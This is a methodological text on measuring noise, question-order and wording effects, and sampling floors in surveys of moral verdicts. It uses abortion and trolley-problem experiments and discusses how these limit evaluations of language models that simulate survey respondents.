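Suppose a researcher asks people to rate a set of acts, and the ratings of any two people correlate at 0.3 across the acts. The averages of 25 people have a reliability of 0.91, so the ceiling for a forecaster of those averages is 0.96. With 1,000 people the ceiling is 0.999. (Here differences between people count as noise too, since the forecaster is predicting only the average.)

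Researchers can estimate this reliability without questioning anyone twice. They divide the respondents into two random halves, average the ratings of each act within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation, r, underestimates the reliability of the full sample's averages because each half has fewer people. The Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 corrects it to 2r/(1 + r), the split-half reliability. If r is 0.80, the reliability is 0.89 and the noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, is 0.94.

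Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used this method for 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked, in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They randomly split the raters into groups of 12 and 13, repeated this 20 times, and averaged the correlations before correcting them. They also trained each image model ten times from different random starting points and used the correlation between the runs' predictions to adjust the ceiling for the model's noise. Several of the models reached about 80% of the ceiling.

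#### Errors in the ceiling itself

A noise ceiling estimated from few questions can be imprecise. If r is 0.80 across only 20 acts, a 95% confidence interval for the ceiling runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. A model with a correlation of 0.90 would reach 92% of the ceiling at the top of that interval, but would appear to exceed the ceiling at the bottom.

Memory of earlier answers makes noise look smaller than it is and can make a ceiling too high. Park and colleagues compared their two-week correlations with Hout and Hastings' reliabilities, which are meant to exclude real change. The two-week correlation was higher for 108 of 131 questions. For questions about sex, sexuality and abortion, the two-week correlations averaged 0.90 and the reliabilities averaged 0.82, which imply ceilings of 0.95 and 0.91. Memory might explain the difference, but so might participants answering online without an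 interviewer. If memory is the reason, the corrected correlations above are slightly too low.

Other errors make the estimated ceiling too low. Maier and colleagues showed mathematically and in simulations that common methods underestimate the true ceiling in some settings. One method estimates noise from the differences between repeated recordings. If the recordings come from different people, or from the same person in different states, this method counts lasting differences between those people or states as noise. The same mistake is possible with moral verdicts. If a researcher estimates the ceiling from how well one person's ratings match everyone else's, a model given information about that person could exceed it.

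When there is little signal, the same method can err in the other direction. Its estimate of the signal sometimes comes out negative by chance. Researchers replace those negative estimates with zero but keep the estimates that are too high by chance, which makes the average too high. A ceiling is therefore especially suspect for a question on which people hardly differ.

### Observed and settled disagreement

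Noise also makes people seem more divided than they are, especially on questions where nearly everyone agrees. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a slip turned a settled 95/5 split into a recorded 86/14 split. This raises the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree from 9.5% to 24%. When the settled split is 60/40, the same noise raises that chance only from 48% to 49%.

In general, if a share p of people approve and everyone has a chance e of giving the opposite answer, the survey will show:

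observed approval = p + e(1 − 2p)

A larger sample does not remove this error, because the slips push the result towards 50/50 on average. If the researcher knows e, the formula can be reversed:

p = (observed approval − e) / (1 − 2e)

With 14% observed approval and e = 0.1, this gives the settled 5%. A retest can help to estimate e. Out of 100 people with a settled split of 95/5, the expected answers in two interviews would be:

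| | Approve the second time | Disapprove the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the first time | 5 | 9 |
| Disapprove the first time | 9 | 77 |

Retest agreement is 82%, which implies e = 0.1 if everyone is equally likely to slip. But the retest correlation is only 0.25, because most of the people who approve in either interview are opponents who slipped. Even a perfect forecaster of settled verdicts could therefore expect a correlation of at most 0.50 with the answers from one interview.

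The same table also fits a population in which nobody firmly approves. Suppose 61 of the 100 people always disapprove, and the other 39 have no firm verdict and approve 36% of the time. The expected numbers are practically identical. A third interview would help distinguish the two populations, because about 3.7 people in 100 would approve all three times in the first, but only about 1.8 in the second. With just two interviews, any figure for settled disagreement depends on an assumption about how people waver.

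On a rating scale, noise adds to the spread of answers. If reliability is 0.76, the standard deviation of steady verdicts is √0.76, or 0.87, times that of the recorded answers. The best simulation of the Americans has the same ratio. This may be a coincidence, since the 0.76 comes from a different type of correlation, but it shows that a forecaster who predicts less variety than the survey found may be leaving out noise rather than real disagreement.

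A forecaster who wants to match the next survey should still include that noise, so if people's settled views split 95/5, the right forecast would be 86/14.

### A model that agrees with itself

Park and colleagues also retested language models, running two of their simulations a second time for 200 participants. The interview simulation gave the same answer both times on 96% of the survey questions, and the one that also used survey answers did so on 95%. The participants themselves did so on 80%.

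This consistency is not evidence that the answers are right. A program that always answers "never justifiable" would be perfectly consistent. Park and colleagues also ran a simulation 200 times with no information about any participant, and on 83% of the questions all 200 runs gave the same answer.

The clearest evidence that a simulation's answers can be consistent but mostly wrong comes from five economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Choices from two runs of the interview simulation correlated at 0.84 across people. The simulated choices correlated at only 0.11 with the participants' real choices, although the participants' own retest correlation was 0.44.

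Inconsistency in a model's own answers lowers their correlation with people's answers. GPT-4o's interview simulation repeated only 79% of its answers, close to the 81% for the same 100 participants. On ordered questions, its correlation with people's answers was 0.51, against 0.57 for Claude Opus 5.5. After correction for noise in both the models' and people's answers, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.66. Much of Claude Opus 5.5's advantage on this measure therefore came from steadier answers, and averaging several runs of GPT-4o would probably have narrowed the gap.

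Simulated people can also be too consistent from one question to another. Psychologists often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to related questions agree more closely. On a personality questionnaire, alpha was 0.84 for the American participants and 0.90 to 0.92 for the simulations that used interviews or survey answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also describe their simulated employees as over-coherent, and warn that this makes statistics like alpha look better than the human data justify.

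## Randomised survey experiments: wording and question order

People also answer differently when the wording of a question or the questions before it change. Survey researchers measure this with a split-ballot experiment. They randomly assign each respondent to one of two versions of a questionnaire that differ only in one detail, such as a word or the order of two questions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, religion and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in the questionnaire must be the cause.

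Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of the best-known experiments of this kind in the United States. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) archives the data from more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys. Small effects are easy to miss with this design. If 1,000 people are split in half and opinion is close to even, the halves have to differ by about six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

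### The abortion order experiment

In 1979, Schuman, Presser and Ludwig asked about 600 Americans whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to have a legal abortion, and whether a woman should be able to have one if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby.

When the question about the married woman came first, 60.7% said yes. When it came after the question about a birth defect, 48.1% did, so whether a majority appeared to be in favour depended on the order. Answers to the birth-defect question hardly changed (84.0% when it came first, 83.0% when it came second).

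Bishop and colleagues tested the abortion questions again in 1985, with results that Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, describe as puzzlingly inconsistent. Bumpass (1997), in *The Measurement of Public Opinion on Abortion*, confirmed the earlier result more clearly by asking whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion for any reason. The share who agreed was 60% when this question came first and 48% when it followed a series of specific reasons.

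The largest test is by Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*. Between 2013 and 2015 they repeated this experiment and one other in 12 countries, with 25,640 respondents in 14 samples. The table gives the share of each sample that would allow the married woman an abortion:

| Sample | Asked first | Asked after the birth-defect question | Drop (points) |
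|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (GESIS Panel) | 77.7% | 56.9% | 20.8 |
| Germany (German Internet Panel) | 80.2% | 59.6% | 20.6 |
| Portugal | 66.4% | 52.0% | 14.4 |
| United Kingdom | 76.8% | 64.1% | 12.7 |
| Netherlands | 72.7% | 60.8% | 11.9 |
| Taiwan | 77.3% | 66.3% | 11.0 |
| Norway | 85.9% | 75.2% | 10.7 |
| Iceland | 86.2% | 75.8% | 10.4 |
| United States (Gallup) | 65.0% | 54.8% | 10.2 |
| Denmark | 91.5% | 81.6% | 9.9 |
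| Canada | 80.1% | 72.1% | 8.0 |
| United States (TESS) | 56.3% | 50.8% | 5.5 |
| Sweden | 93.4% | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| Japan | 41.2% | 42.9% | −1.7 |

The average drop across the 14 samples is 10.6 points, close to the 12.6 points in the original experiment more than 30 years earlier. Twelve of the drops are statistically significant. The smaller American drop narrowly misses significance, but with about 1,000 respondents, it is compatible with a true drop of anywhere from zero to about 12 points, so it does not contradict the Gallup result. The two German samples, from separate panels, show almost exactly the same drop.

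Japan is the real exception, because its sample was large enough to make a drop of more than about three points unlikely. Stark and colleagues call this puzzling, since Japanese respondents also saw a birth defect as a much better reason for an abortion than not wanting more children. The interview method may explain the result. Japan was the only country where interviewers questioned everyone face to face, while most of the other samples answered online. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the country.

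Question order affected answers to the birth-defect question much less, by 3.5 points at most. The change was statistically significant only in Norway, and one significant result in 14 samples is about what chance would produce.

### Why the order matters

Schuman and Presser, quoted in Smith's *Contradictions on the Abortion Scale* (1981), suggested that people subtract the first case from the second. Someone who hears the question about the married woman first may say yes with a possible birth defect in mind. If they have just answered a question about birth defects, they will assume that the next question is about something else, and may find it easier to say no.

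Another explanation is contrast. Not wanting more children may seem a weak reason to someone who has just considered a serious birth defect, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

Both explanations work only if people see a birth defect as the better reason. Stark and colleagues tested this by comparing the support for each reason among people who heard it first. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden the two reasons had nearly equal support, so neither explanation predicts the order effects found in all three countries.

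This is weaker evidence against contrast than it looks. In Denmark, 91% would allow an abortion in either case, and a yes/no question cannot show whether they found one reason more convincing than the other. A Dane who would accept both reasons when asked about them separately might still find one more convincing when asked about them together.

Subtraction has other problems. Bishop and colleagues asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman, and nobody mentioned birth defects. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, also points out that subtraction should affect only people who accept a birth defect as a reason, since the others have nothing to subtract. He divided the 1979 respondents accordingly:

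| Answer to the birth-defect question | Allow for married woman, asked first | Allow for married woman, asked second | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69.2% of 253 | 56.1% of 246 | 13.1 |
| No | 19.2% of 52 | 6.4% of 47 | 12.8 |

The drops are almost identical, but the second row compares 10 people with 3. The 95% confidence interval for that drop runs from about zero to 26 points, so the effect among opponents could be much smaller.

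Smith suggests that the earlier question changes how people understand the later one. Asked on its own, the question about the married woman may make people think of poverty, illness and other reasons for not wanting a child. Asked after a question about a specific medical reason, it seems to be about a woman who simply does not want another baby. This would affect everyone, whatever they think about birth defects, and it could happen as easily in Scandinavia as in Portugal. If Smith is right, the two groups understood the question differently, so neither percentage is a mistake.

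Education makes little difference to the size of the effect. In the original experiment, people with more schooling were affected as much as those with less. When Stark and colleagues pooled their samples, they found a slightly smaller effect among the more educated, but this was not consistent across countries.

### Changing the words

Some wording changes alter the meaning of a question. When Bumpass specified that the pregnancy was in its first three months, 55% agreed that abortion should be legal for any reason, compared with 44% when he gave no duration. The detail had little effect on answers about rape, birth defects or the woman's health, but it raised support where the woman was single, short of money or did not want more children. People who say no in these cases may be imagining a later pregnancy than those who say yes.

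Other changes seem to leave the meaning alone. Turner, Crawford and colleagues (2022), in *When Reverse-Oriented Item Formats are Not Polar Opposites*, asked 2,204 Americans from an online opt-in panel whether abortion should be legal in various circumstances, and whether it should be illegal. Half answered the "legal" version first. After reversing the scores for "illegal", so that 5 always meant the most support for legal abortion, these were the average answers to whichever version came first:

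| Circumstances | "Should it be legal?" | "Should it be illegal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related (such as rape or danger to the woman) | 3.55 | 3.23 |
| Socioeconomic (such as low income) | 2.83 | 2.99 |
| Difference | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The word "illegal" lowered support for abortion on health grounds and raised it on socioeconomic grounds. A general tendency to say yes cannot explain this, because it would have made the "legal" version look more favourable on both grounds. The effects were modest (0.32 and 0.16 points on a five-point scale), but Americans seem to distinguish three times as sharply between the two kinds of reason in one version as in the other, which matters when forecasting that distinction.

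Some respondents may have overlooked the "il" in "illegal". Their answers would then count in the wrong direction and pull both averages towards the midpoint of 3, as happened here. However, the effect on the health questions was largest among people with a college degree, who are probably not the group most likely to misread the word. In this experiment, Turner and colleagues found that respondents gave similar answers to each version whether it came first or second.

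#### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

Psychologists use many different words to ask for moral verdicts. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested four of them on 740 people in the United States. Everyone read 15 short stories about acts such as diverting a runaway trolley, keeping a lost wallet, lying and consensual incest. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that each act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each person saw only one of the four words, and half of the participants saw it with "morally" in front.

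The choice of word made little difference. Across all 15 stories, the averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. Wording had no detectable effect for stories about deceit, bad luck, and harm compared with offence, although the study was large enough to find small effects.

The effects were larger for acts that disgust people but harm nobody. People rated unconventional eating habits 0.72 points more acceptable when the question included "morally", perhaps because the word reminded them that bad manners are not a moral offence. They also rated victimless acts such as incest 0.71 points less "blameworthy" than "inappropriate". Neither difference moved the average to the other side of the midpoint. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare studies that use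 different words, though they advise caution with blame and disgust.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, object that a small effect can still matter in theory. Their own study used dilemmas in which a small moral transgression would prevent a greater harm. Each of 660 participants judged the same dilemma three times: once where the act was legal, once where it carried four years in prison, and once with no mention of the law. They answered using six terms, including "wrong", "blame" and "impermissible". (Despite the title, they did not compare "right" with "permitted" directly.)

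The act's legal status affected participants' judgements more than the wording did. On a seven-point scale, average condemnation was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned and 4.37 when the act was a crime. The effect appeared with all six terms but was nearly twice as strong for "impermissible", which can mean either immoral or against the rules. Participants also judged the sacrifice more harshly when asked whether the character should make it or whether it was the best action.

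Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal recruited 1,397 people and dropped more than half of them for failing to take the legal information into account, so the effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller. The differences between terms were clear in the analysis that grouped answers by participant, but in the one that grouped them by dilemma, adding the terms did not significantly improve the model.

#### A word that works in some countries

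A wording effect can vary by country. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposes all religion should be allowed to give a public speech. Support was 65.8%, but 71.7% when the question referred to "the freedom to speak".

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands but not in the other six. They attribute this difference to how much each culture values freedom. If so, translating a question accurately is not enough to make it equivalent, because the same wording may affect answers in only some countries.

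### Order effects in moral dilemmas

In the study of 15 stories, order mattered more than wording. Three of the stories were versions of the trolley problem. In one, described earlier, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track. In another, someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop it. The average rating of all three was 3.73 when the side track came first and 4.90 when the footbridge did, a difference of 1.17 points on a nine-point scale. Averaged over all the stories, ratings for any two of the four adjectives differed by at most 0.36. For unconventional eating, reversing the order of a private and a public version changed the average by 0.55.

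Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, even though the trolley problem is a standard example in ethics. Cases with a matching moral structure often affected each other unequally. For example, order changed judgements of the side-track case more than judgements of the footbridge case, so people who saw the footbridge case first were more likely to rate the two as equivalent.

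The order also affected whether philosophers later endorsed principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Someone who has just rated the two trolley cases as equivalent has less reason to accept a principle that distinguishes between them.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave expertise a better chance of reducing bias in their second study, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to think about other versions of each case, and made those participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

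Neither the delay nor the instructions reduced the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion about it or claimed expertise on it. The same was true of a second test, in which people's choice between disaster plans depended on whether the plans were described by how many people they would save or how many would die. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the findings on philosophers.

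Other moral verdicts are probably harder to move, because researchers chose the cases in these experiments for giving people reasons to answer either way. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that people answer an attitude question by recalling a sample of their beliefs, and that earlier questions make some beliefs easier to recall. Earlier questions can therefore change the answer of someone whose beliefs conflict, but they have little effect on someone whose beliefs all support the same answer. In one of their experiments, support for legal abortion was higher among people who had first answered questions about women's rights than among people who had first answered questions about traditional values.

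This account fits much of the evidence. Question order barely changed support for abortion in the case of a birth defect, which most people accept, but strongly changed support for abortion when a woman wants no more children. Sweden had the highest support in the second case and one of the smallest drops. Norway and Denmark fit less well, with drops of about ten points despite initial support of 86% and 92%.

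### How common are these effects?

Published experiments give an exaggerated impression of order effects, because researchers tend to study pairs of questions that they expect to affect each other. The best-known order effect outside moral questions is from 1948. When Americans were first asked whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% said yes. The figure rose to 73% among those first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Silber and colleagues report that when other researchers repeated this experiment in 36 samples, the effect was significant in only 36% of them. The effect was clear when the samples were combined, so many of the samples without a significant effect may just have had too few respondents.

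Smith checked for unplanned context effects in 358 questions that appeared in different contexts for different respondents in the 1988 General Social Survey. After allowing for the survey's sample design, he found 14 significant differences and judged that about six were real. Schuman and Presser had similarly checked 113 questions in a Detroit survey and thought that about three differences were real.

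On these figures, one question in 40 to 60 has an unplanned order effect. Smith considers this an underestimate, because both surveys kept related questions together in a fixed order. The comparison therefore could not test for effects between closely related questions, where they are most likely. He suspects that order effects within such blocks are typical. They go unnoticed because researchers reuse the whole block without rearranging it.

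### What the World Values Survey cannot reveal

The World Values Survey's questions about whether acts are justifiable form a block of this kind. The wave 7 questionnaire lists the 19 acts in a single order. Abortion is eighth, immediately after homosexuality and prostitution, which follow acts such as theft, tax evasion and bribery. The block comes after questions about religion.

Each of these neighbouring questions could plausibly affect answers about abortion. Abortion might seem more acceptable by comparison after theft and bribery, while thinking about God might make some people less willing to justify it. The data cannot show whether either happens, because the survey did not randomise the order of the acts. It did not randomise the wording either, so the data also cannot show what would change if the scale ran from "always" to "never", or if the question said "acceptable" instead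 of "justifiable".

People who choose an extreme label may also hold a more moderate view. Between 1977 and 1980, the General Social Survey asked about six specific reasons for abortion and then whether a woman should be able to have one for any reason. Smith (1981) found that 14.4% of those who said yes to the general question had just rejected at least one specific reason. These people had less schooling and smaller vocabularies on average than those who consistently approved. Smith concludes that most of them had misunderstood the general question and were moderate opponents of abortion. Some of the 76 Greeks who said in 2017 that abortion is "always" justifiable would probably also reject it in certain cases.

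One advantage of a fixed order is that comparisons between countries are fair if the order affects every country equally. Stark and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. Across their samples, the percentages from one order correlated at 0.91 with those from the other, and they say researchers comparing countries would reach nearly the same conclusions with either order.

The correlation overstates the agreement because it ignores changes in the size of the gaps. When the question about the married woman came first, Swedish support was 13 to 16 points higher than German support, depending on the German sample. When it came second, the gap was 30 to 33 points. The ranking also changed, with both German samples slightly more permissive than the British one when that question came first and less permissive when it came second.

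Question order can also change how much groups within a country differ. Bumpass found that Republicans and Democrats differed much less on abortion for any reason when that question came first than when it came last. Catholics and non-Baptist Protestants showed the same pattern.

Comparisons are even less secure when the questionnaires differ. If a researcher had asked Germans the birth-defect question first and Portuguese respondents the question about the married woman first, Portugal would have appeared 7 to 10 points more permissive than Germany, although Germany was more permissive whenever both countries received the same order. Something similar could happen in the joint file that combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. The two surveys use the same ten-point scale but partly different lists of acts, so their respondents answer the abortion question after different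 questions.

Translation and interview method can also affect answers. Everyone who answers in Greek receives the Greek wording, so any effect of the translation looks like a feature of Greek opinion. Researchers could separate the two by randomly assigning bilingual people to a language, though bilingual people may not be typical of either country. They could measure the effect of interview method, which partly changed in Greece between 2017 and 2025, by randomly assigning people in the same country to answer an interviewer or use a screen.

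### The limit on a single forecast

If two versions of a question produce different verdict distributions, one forecast cannot match both. Let p₁ and p₂ be the distributions from the two versions, d the distance between them and q any forecast. For total variation, Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance, going from p₁ to p₂ by way of q can never be shorter than going directly:

d = distance(p₁, p₂) ≤ distance(p₁, q) + distance(q, p₂)

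The two distances on the right sum to at least d, so every forecast is at least d/2 from one of the two distributions. With total variation and Wasserstein distance, the average of p₁ and p₂ is exactly d/2 from each. Kullback-Leibler divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Jensen-Shannon divergence does not either, but its square root does, so the larger of the forecast's divergences from the two versions must be at least a quarter of the divergence between the versions.

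For a yes/no question, total variation distance is simply the difference between the two percentages. For rating scales, Wasserstein distance is at least as large as the difference between the averages. The experiments above therefore imply these limits:

| What changed | Distance between versions | Smallest possible error on the worse-predicted version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the abortion questions, Germany (GESIS Panel) | 20.8 points | 10.4 points |
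| Order of the abortion questions, United States, 1979 | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Mention of the first three months, United States | 11 points | 5.5 points |
| "Freedom" to speak, United States, 1974 | 5.9 points | about 3 points |
| Order of the abortion questions, Sweden | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Order of the trolley cases | at least 1.17 steps | at least 0.58 steps |
| "Wrong" or "blameworthy", average of 15 stories | at least 0.36 steps | at least 0.18 steps |

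The same reasoning applies to gaps between countries. The gap between Sweden and Germany changes by about 17 points with question order, so any single forecast of it must be off by at least 8.6 points in one of the two orders.

These figures contain sampling error, so Sweden's true difference could be from about 1 to 6 points. On a ten-point scale, two random groups would show some distance even if they received identical questions. Before treating d as an effect of wording, a researcher should check that it exceeds the distance between two groups of the same size that received the same version.

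The best single forecast for two versions of a question depends on the score. Suppose the versions of a yes/no question count equally and their shares of yes answers differ by d. Under total variation, a forecast that matches one version has errors of 0 and d, while the midpoint has two errors of d/2, so both average d/2. Under squared error, the midpoint does better, averaging d²/4 instead of d²/2.

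The limit disappears if the forecaster is told which version people received and can forecast each version separately. A language model given only the abortion item from the World Values Survey lacks this information. It forecasts answers to the question asked alone, but the respondents had just judged seven other acts. Including the earlier questions in the prompt would make the comparison fairer, even if it did not make the forecast more accurate.

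### Giving a model both versions

A split-ballot experiment can also test whether a model predicts the effect of a question's context as well as the level of support. The researcher asks for a forecast under each version and compares the predicted change with the change in people's answers. For the German GESIS Panel, three imaginary models might do as follows:

| | Asked first | Asked second | Drop (points) | Average error (points) |
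|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.7% | 56.9% | 20.8 | |
| Model 1 | 67% | 67% | 0 | 10.4 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 69% | 21 | 12.2 |
| Model 3 | 57% | 78% | −21 | 20.9 |

Model 1 has the lowest average error but predicts no effect of order. Model 2 overestimates both results but predicts the drop between them almost perfectly, so it would be more useful to a survey designer choosing between two questionnaires.

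To test whether a model predicts question-order effects, a researcher who simulates respondents by repeated sampling has to ask each one both questions in the same conversation, so that the model's input for the second question includes the first question and its answer. If the model instead estimates percentages for a whole population, the researcher has to state in the prompt which question people heard first.

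A good test would also include changes that hardly affect people's answers. A model that shifted its predictions by ten points whenever the wording changed would predict the average abortion effect well, but it would be wrong about the many stories in which "wrong" and "forbidden" gave nearly the same result. Japan and Sweden are useful for the same reason, because a model that had only learned that the birth-defect question lowers support would predict too large a drop in both.

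A model may also have learned the percentages from the 1979 American experiment, which appear in many articles and textbooks. The country results are less famous but have been public since 2018. Experiments run after the model's training ended would give the clearest evidence of whether it can predict how people respond to a question's wording and order.

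## Sampling theory: how many respondents a comparison needs

A survey interviews only some of a country's people, so even a perfect forecast of the population won't match the survey exactly. This gap is the noise floor. For groups with few respondents, it can be large enough to change which groups a model seems to predict badly.

### The noise floor

Let pᵢ be the share of the population that gives answer i, and p̂ᵢ the share in a random sample of n people. A perfect forecaster predicts pᵢ. When two distributions are close, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly a weighted sum of squared differences:

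JSD(p̂, p) ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

This step replaces the logarithms with the first terms of a series, which *A non-negative expansion for small Jensen-Shannon Divergences* (2008) works out. The squared difference for answer i averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so that answer adds (1 − pᵢ)/(8n) to the divergence. The shares of all k answers sum to 1, which gives:

expected JSD ≈ (k − 1) / (8n)

For a ten-point question and 50 respondents, the floor is a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 9/400, or 0.0225 in natural units. Dividing by 0.693 gives 0.032 bits, and taking the square root gives a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.18. With 1,000 respondents, the distance is 0.04. In this approximation, the floor depends on the number of respondents and the number of answer options, but not on how respondents are spread across those options.

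If the forecast is itself a sample, such as the answers of m simulated people, it adds noise too. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026), a study of how banks can monitor credit-risk models, derives the distribution of the divergence for two samples. Its average is (k − 1)/8 × (1/n + 1/m). When the two samples are the same size, the expected divergence is therefore twice as large as with an exact forecast, and the distance is about 41% larger.

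Total variation distance has a floor too. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, who compared eight language models with small groups of American survey respondents, use this approximation:

expected TV ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

In their simulations it was within 4% of the exact value for groups as small as 20. The same reasoning, applied to cumulative shares, gives a floor for Wasserstein distance. With ten equally common answers, the floors are:

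| Respondents | Jensen-Shannon, exact percentages forecast | Jensen-Shannon, forecast from an equally large sample | Total variation, exact percentages | Wasserstein divided by 9, exact percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 350 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Halving any of these distances takes four times as many respondents. For the 1,179 Greeks who rated abortion in 2017, the total variation floor is about 0.03. For 100 people with the same spread of answers, it is 0.11, almost half of the 0.24 that the equal-shares forecast scored against the full sample.

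### Where the formula breaks down

Karasan and Hekimoğlu checked their result by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples from the same ten-answer distribution. The average divergence was 0.0023, which is what the formula gives for two samples of 1,000. (They state the sample size as 500, but the formula would then give 0.0045.)

The formula is less accurate for rare answers. An exact calculation, which averages over every number of people who might give an answer, shows how much a rare answer really adds to the divergence:

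| Expected number of respondents giving the answer | Real contribution, as a multiple of the formula's |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.10 |

The formula's result can therefore be too low or too high. With ten equally common answers, it gives a distance of 0.18 for 50 respondents and 0.33 for 15, but the exact distances are 0.19 and 0.39. The result is too high when nearly everyone condemns an act and each of the other nine answers has a true share of 0.1%. Most of those answers will not appear among 50 respondents, and the exact distance is only 0.09, half of what the formula predicts.

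*Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) encounters the same problem with rare words and estimates the bias from the number of different words expected in the sample. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend an expected count of at least five for every answer. If any count is lower, they advise merging neighbouring answers or using methods that do not rely on the approximation. On a moral question, merging could hide the difference between "never" and the next answer on the scale.

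### Why a model can look worse on minorities

Suppose a model's true Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.15 for both a majority and a minority, and the survey includes 1,000 people from the majority and 50 from the minority. As long as the errors are small, the floor roughly adds to the divergence, so the measured distances will be about 0.16 and 0.23. The model will seem to misrepresent the minority much more, only because the survey included fewer of them.

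Group sizes often differ this much. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided World Values Survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and compared three models with the 63 groups that had at least ten members. They used the question about how important God is in people's lives and avoided the abortion item because models might refuse to answer it. They contrast a group of 15 with one of 350. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, a perfect forecast would have a normalised Wasserstein distance of about 0.09 from the smaller group and 0.02 from the larger one. The models' average distances ranged from 0.17 to 0.44 across models and countries, so sampling noise cannot explain most of the error, but it could easily change the order of the groups.

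Rennard and Xypolopoulos found this effect in 15 surveys from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They grouped people by one, two or three traits and kept groups with at least 20 respondents. Raw errors were largest for rare combinations such as Republican atheists, which were also the smallest groups. Among groups with at least 100 respondents, rarity and error were unrelated. This is good evidence that much of the original pattern came from noise rather than from models struggling with people who defy stereotypes. It doesn't establish this for the rarest combinations, which seldom reach 100 respondents.

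*SimBench* avoids the problem by leaving out groups that combine traits. Hu and colleagues judged that only five of its 20 datasets, each a large survey, had enough participants even for groups defined by a single trait. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it excludes the groups that researchers are most tempted to simulate. A single wave of a major American panel contains only about 30 Black Republicans, according to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, but a model can simulate a thousand for very little money.

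### How many respondents a sample is worth

The n in these formulas is the size of a simple random sample. Weighting usually makes a survey less precise than its number of interviews suggests, because a few people with large weights can dominate the result. Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, where w is each person's weight:

effective n = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 500 people have a weight of 1 and another 500 have a weight of 3, the effective sample is 2,000²/5,000, or 800. The formula assumes that weights are unrelated to the answers, so it is only a rough guide. In the Pew data, the number of respondents averaged 1.8 to 2.0 times the effective sample. At that ratio, a group of 50 has an effective sample of 25 to 28, and its Jensen-Shannon floor on a ten-point question rises from 0.18 to about 0.25.

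Clustering also reduces the effective sample size. If interviewers question b people in each village, and the answers of two people from the same village correlate at r, the effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by 1 + (b − 1)r. With ten interviews per village and a correlation of 0.05, 1,200 interviews give about as much precision as 830 independent ones.

Simulated samples, too, can be smaller than they look. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) considers 500 simulated respondents who each either choose an option or don't. If their answers were independent and half of them chose the option, a perfect simulation would be off by 1.8 percentage points on average. But many respondents shared the same description, so there were only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, which raises the expected error to between 3.7 and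 5.3 points.

No formula for effective sample size corrects for the wrong people taking part. If 50% of a population approve of an act but 60% of those who join an online panel do, the expected squared error of the panel's result is:

bias² + variance / n = 0.1² + 0.24 / n

With 100 panel members, the typical error is 11 points. With 10,000, it is still 10, the same as for a random sample of 25. Weighting by age or education can reduce the panel's bias, but only if members have the same views as non-members of the same age and education.

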